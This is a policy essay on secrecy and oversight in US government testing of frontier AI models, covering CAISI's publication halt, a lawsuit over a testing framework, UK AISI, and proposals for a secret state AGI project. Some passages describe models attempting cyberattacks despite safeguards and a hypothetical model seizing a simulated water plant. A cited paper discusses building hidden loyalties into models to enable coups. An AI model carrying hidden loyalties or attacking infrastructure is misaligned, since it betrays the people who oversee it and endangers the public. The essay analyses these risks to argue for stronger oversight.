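Security was a real reason for secrecy in early 1945, when even the word "plutonium" was secret. That reason largely disappeared in August, when the government announced that it had made a plutonium bomb. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, Colonel O. G. Haywood, instructed colleagues to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He did not mention the risk of helping an enemy. The committee concluded that officials had kept the injections secret after the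 war to avoid embarrassment and legal liability.

Other secrets had a better justification. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State, partly so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plants. Publishing the details would have given the Soviet Union useful information, but keeping them secret meant that people downwind did not find out until 1986 that they had been breathing the iodine.

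Congress had many of the facts long before the inquiry. In 1986 the staff of a House subcommittee led by Edward Markey described 31 experiments on about 700 people, but this led to little action. The public paid attention only in 1993, after Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, identified some of the plutonium patients. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then opened her department's files, and Clinton ordered other agencies to search theirs. The inquiry came nearly 50 years after Cade's injection, and it succeeded largely because the president wanted it to.

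The 2009 order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But few officials write down such a motive as plainly as Haywood did, so outsiders usually have to infer it from what the government withholds and whether its stated reason fits.

### How CAISI went quiet

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test before release. The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website without explanation, according to *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*, a Reuters story carried by Republic World. The Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order.

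President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the opening document in a lawsuit by a non-profit organisation, sets out the order's two main instructions on testing. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". They had the same time to write a voluntary framework for companies, covering early government access and the choice of "trusted partners" who could use a model before the public. The order did not describe this framework as classified.

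About a week later, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued testing in private. The Hindustan Times reports that some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and that others were resentful because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

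CAISI seems to have had little influence on that month's largest decision, the export controls on Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI staff appear to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, but that their evaluation had little effect on the outcome. Nobody in government or at the companies was legally required to consider it.

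Members of Congress began asking about the silence that summer. In a letter released on 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the government's policy on restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the missing web page, the halt to publication and the departures of two directors, and requested a reply by 1 September (Khanna, 2026).

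The halt may not have been total. Khanna quoted a preliminary evaluation in which CAISI and UK AISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. He complained partly that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

Officials do not have to answer letters like these. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally decides whether to do so. In a letter to Kratsios that August about a different programme, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) acknowledged that, as the minority, they could not compel him to testify.

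### The lawsuit over the framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official reportedly said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy requested the text four days later and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the trusted partners, the legal basis for the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house through which companies and the government share information about software flaws. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right urged the White House to release the framework.

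The lawsuit alleges that Congress had not seen the framework either. GOLD EAGLE relied on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information, and that protection was about to expire. Members were due to vote that autumn on whether to extend it, without knowing the terms on which companies took part in GOLD EAGLE.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that officials sent to Protect Democracy. Seven pages were the framework, dated 31 July. Another seven were a draft of the executive order, which the government cited as the record covering the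 programme's legal authority. The other 46 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

Meanwhile, the White House was seeking closer ties with CAISI. On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at CAISI.

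### Do the government's reasons hold up?

Officials have mostly cited national security as the reason for not publishing assessments. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed report on which model attacks best and how to get round its safeguards could help criminals choose one. This is a good reason to withhold parts of an assessment, but a weaker one for publishing nothing, since CAISI had published assessments before and could have left out the methods.

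The government told Protect Democracy that the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. This seems a fairly persuasive reason to keep the names secret, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves where they could steal it. However, the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming any of them, and excluded companies have a reasonable interest in knowing why they were excluded.

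The case for hiding the framework itself is weaker. In August an official reportedly acknowledged that it was unclassified, yet by October the government was withholding it partly under the exemption for classified information. The official may have been wrong. Agencies may also classify a document after someone has asked for it, if a senior official takes part and considers that document individually. A judge could read the seven-page document in a few minutes and settle the question, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

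The government also claimed that releasing the draft order would expose legal advice and the president's deliberations. Courts often accept such claims, because officials need to discuss drafts candidly. But the government should be able to tell the public which law a programme relies on without releasing a draft, and naming the statute seems unlikely to help a foreign spy.

A White House official attributed the transfer of CAISI's leaders to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A senior Commerce official said Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the unit. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

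No document resembling Haywood's has come to light, so there is no good evidence that officials silenced CAISI to hide an embarrassing result. The halt was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the order. They reported finishing the framework in early August, but CAISI still was not publishing in November, so the original reason no longer explained the halt.

### What Britain publishes

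UK AISI also works with intelligence agencies and handles secrets, but it publishes much more than CAISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) pooled results from tests of more than 30 models, mostly without naming them, so readers could see how fast dangerous abilities were growing without learning which model to misuse. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

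British MPs can question the institute in public. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He said it had not tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 because no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Disclosures like this do little harm to security, and Parliament learns from them which models the institute has not examined. American legislators were struggling to get comparable information.

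Secret work is harder for MPs to check. The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) consists of nine MPs and peers, nominated by the prime minister and appointed by Parliament. It can see classified material from the intelligence agencies, but the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. The ISC has complained for years that governments put security work into ordinary departments without extending its remit to cover that work. UK AISI belongs to such a department. If it did more classified testing, the MPs who question it now might not be able to see that work, which might also fall outside the ISC's remit.

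Britain's openness also depends on voluntary access to American models. According to Politico's sources, cited by ITPro, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official justified this by saying "they're American companies". The request may have been only about who tested the models first. But if UK AISI cannot test a model before release and CAISI does not publish its findings, the public has to rely on the company's account and on any evaluators the company gives access to.

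### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The other members lead the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the Office of Personnel Management, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate the government's AI work and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The announcement did not give it power to test models or stop a release.

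Clayton is a former financial regulator and federal prosecutor. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that he called super intelligence a "national security issue" in an interview the month before and rejected a pause in development. The Brennan Center's Amos Toh told the Associated Press that appointments like Clayton's encourage secrecy and draw attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

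The Super Intelligence Force is hard to oversee. Congress can question Clayton as intelligence director, but he could refuse to discuss his advice to the president. Federal information law covers Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices, according to Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The law generally does not cover White House bodies that only advise the president, so a judge might well rule that the Force is exempt. Moving decisions from the Commerce Department to such a body could reduce public access to records, even if none are classified.

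Outsiders also have fewer published rules for judging the security agencies. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a public framework banning some uses of AI and requiring extra precautions for others. The new memorandum has no equivalent. EPIC campaigns for privacy and dislikes the change, but anyone can check its claim by comparing the two texts.

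To check the companies themselves, the government relies on a voluntary accord that six firms signed in September. It calls for internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by company boards. At a meeting on 3 December, the firms agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check, but a company that hires its own auditor can still limit what the auditor sees. As of November, the government had not explained how it would monitor the results.

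### Should the government build frontier AI in secret?

Some people want the state to go much further than classified testing and develop the most capable models in a classified project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

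He argued that AI companies could not keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that a state that stole the weights, or the methods for training them, could erase America's lead overnight. Officials would therefore have to move the core researchers into secure facilities with strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on what each person could know. He also thought that superintelligence would decide wars, and that it would be reckless to leave such a weapon under the command of a chief executive rather than an elected government, which has courts, a legislature and a long-established military chain of command. He thought the companies could work under contract, as aircraft makers do, so the state would not have to seize them.

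Congress has taken an interest in the security part of this argument. In November 2025 ClearanceJobs reported that an intelligence authorisation bill required an "AI Security Playbook" covering the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearances. Securing existing companies is a much smaller step than creating a state project, but the government would need a security plan in either case.

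In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argue against a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Their main objection is that it would concentrate power. While several companies have comparable models, each can expose or compete with the others, and the government cannot easily use the technology without some company's cooperation. Merging them would remove both restraints. They are less certain how a single project would affect the risk of theft. It would be easier to guard than several, but it would also be a more tempting target, and it might push China to race faster.

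Forethought's later paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this power could be unusually dangerous. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to obey, and some of them may refuse. A leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could replace many of those people with systems that follow his orders. A small group could also build hidden loyalties into a model that others later install throughout the government. Need-to-know rules would make these loyalties harder to notice, because few staff would see the whole system.

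Aschenbrenner's best reply is that concentrating power in private companies could be worse, since nobody votes for a chief executive. But the constitutional checks he relies on are much weaker inside a classified project. Courts may never see the evidence, information requests will fail, and the president might brief only a handful of legislators. Secrecy weakened oversight of the Manhattan Project in this way. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee on wartime waste, dropped an inquiry into the project's Hanford site because the Secretary of War asked him to. The following year officials told a few congressional leaders about the bomb to keep the money coming. Truman learned the main facts only after he became president.

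The number of clearances would be manageable, but citizenship would be a serious obstacle. Suppose the project needed 300 core researchers and 5,000 engineers, technicians and guards. Investigating all 5,300 would add less than 0.3% to DCSA's usual yearly workload. But if 40% of the researchers were foreign citizens, 120 of the 300 could not get a clearance. The other 180 would wait about five months on average, unless the government gave them interim access. If it also used the polygraph at the sensitive setting in the National Research Council's example, about 29 of them would fail despite being loyal.

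Some of the 120 excluded researchers would join companies abroad, as Qian Xuesen joined China's missile programme, and this would undo part of the security the project was meant to provide. Even a state project would not keep out every spy. Los Alamos had fences, censors and guards, but Klaus Fuchs and at least three other people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

A plan narrower than a state project would get much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. The government could help companies guard their model weights, vet the few dozen people at each firm who can copy them, and classify the attack methods that testers discover. Several companies would still compete, and most foreign researchers could keep their jobs. This would not satisfy someone who expects superintelligence within two years and thinks China will steal it. Even so, a state project needs to have overseers who understand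 the work in place before it starts, because its managers will have strong reasons to delay appointing them afterwards.

### Better checks

Congress could begin by hiring its own technical staff and getting them clearances. From 1972 to 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists advised members, until a new majority defunded it. A dozen AI specialists at perhaps $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3.6 million a year, about a third of CAISI's budget. They could tell a senator in Rockefeller's position whether a test result was meaningful. Congress would have to write strict rules on the specialists' shareholdings, because the criminal conflict-of-interest law that applies to Mira does not cover congressional staff. Their clearances would be of most use in restricted briefings, so Congress would also have to guarantee them a place there.

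The United States has precedents for giving cleared outsiders access to secret work. The court that approves intelligence surveillance can appoint independent advisers, including experts in communications technology. In 1997, after the radiation inquiry, Clinton directed that any board reviewing a secret experiment on people include a member from outside the government. An agency that tests models in secret could appoint a university researcher with no financial ties to the companies, give her access to the raw results and let her report to Congress.

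The government could also publish a short summary of each classified test. It might name the model, the dates, the kinds of harm that testers examined and the action officials took, but leave out the questions and methods. Companies will object that an unfavorable summary could lower their share price, and officials will object that even a vague one might reveal secret information. Delaying publication by a few weeks would partly answer both objections. The bigger danger is a misleading summary, like Colonel Nichols's account of the Chicago scientists' poll. Congress's cleared specialists should therefore compare each summary with the full results before publication and be free to say publicly if it is wrong.

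Secrecy about AI should also end sooner. Under the 2009 order, an official who classifies a document must set a date for declassifying it, and ten years is the usual period if no earlier date fits. If AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every five months, they would double 24 times in ten years, and the results of a 2026 test would be mainly of historical interest by the time they were released. A better default for test results would be one year, after which officials would have to give a written reason for any extension.

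Some material should stay secret for longer. An informant inside a hacking group is in danger for life, and a method that breaks one model may also work on its successors. Officials could keep such details in a separate annex with its own release date. In Mira's case, the public could then learn after a year that a model had taken over a simulated water plant in nine of 20 trials, while the method she used stayed classified.
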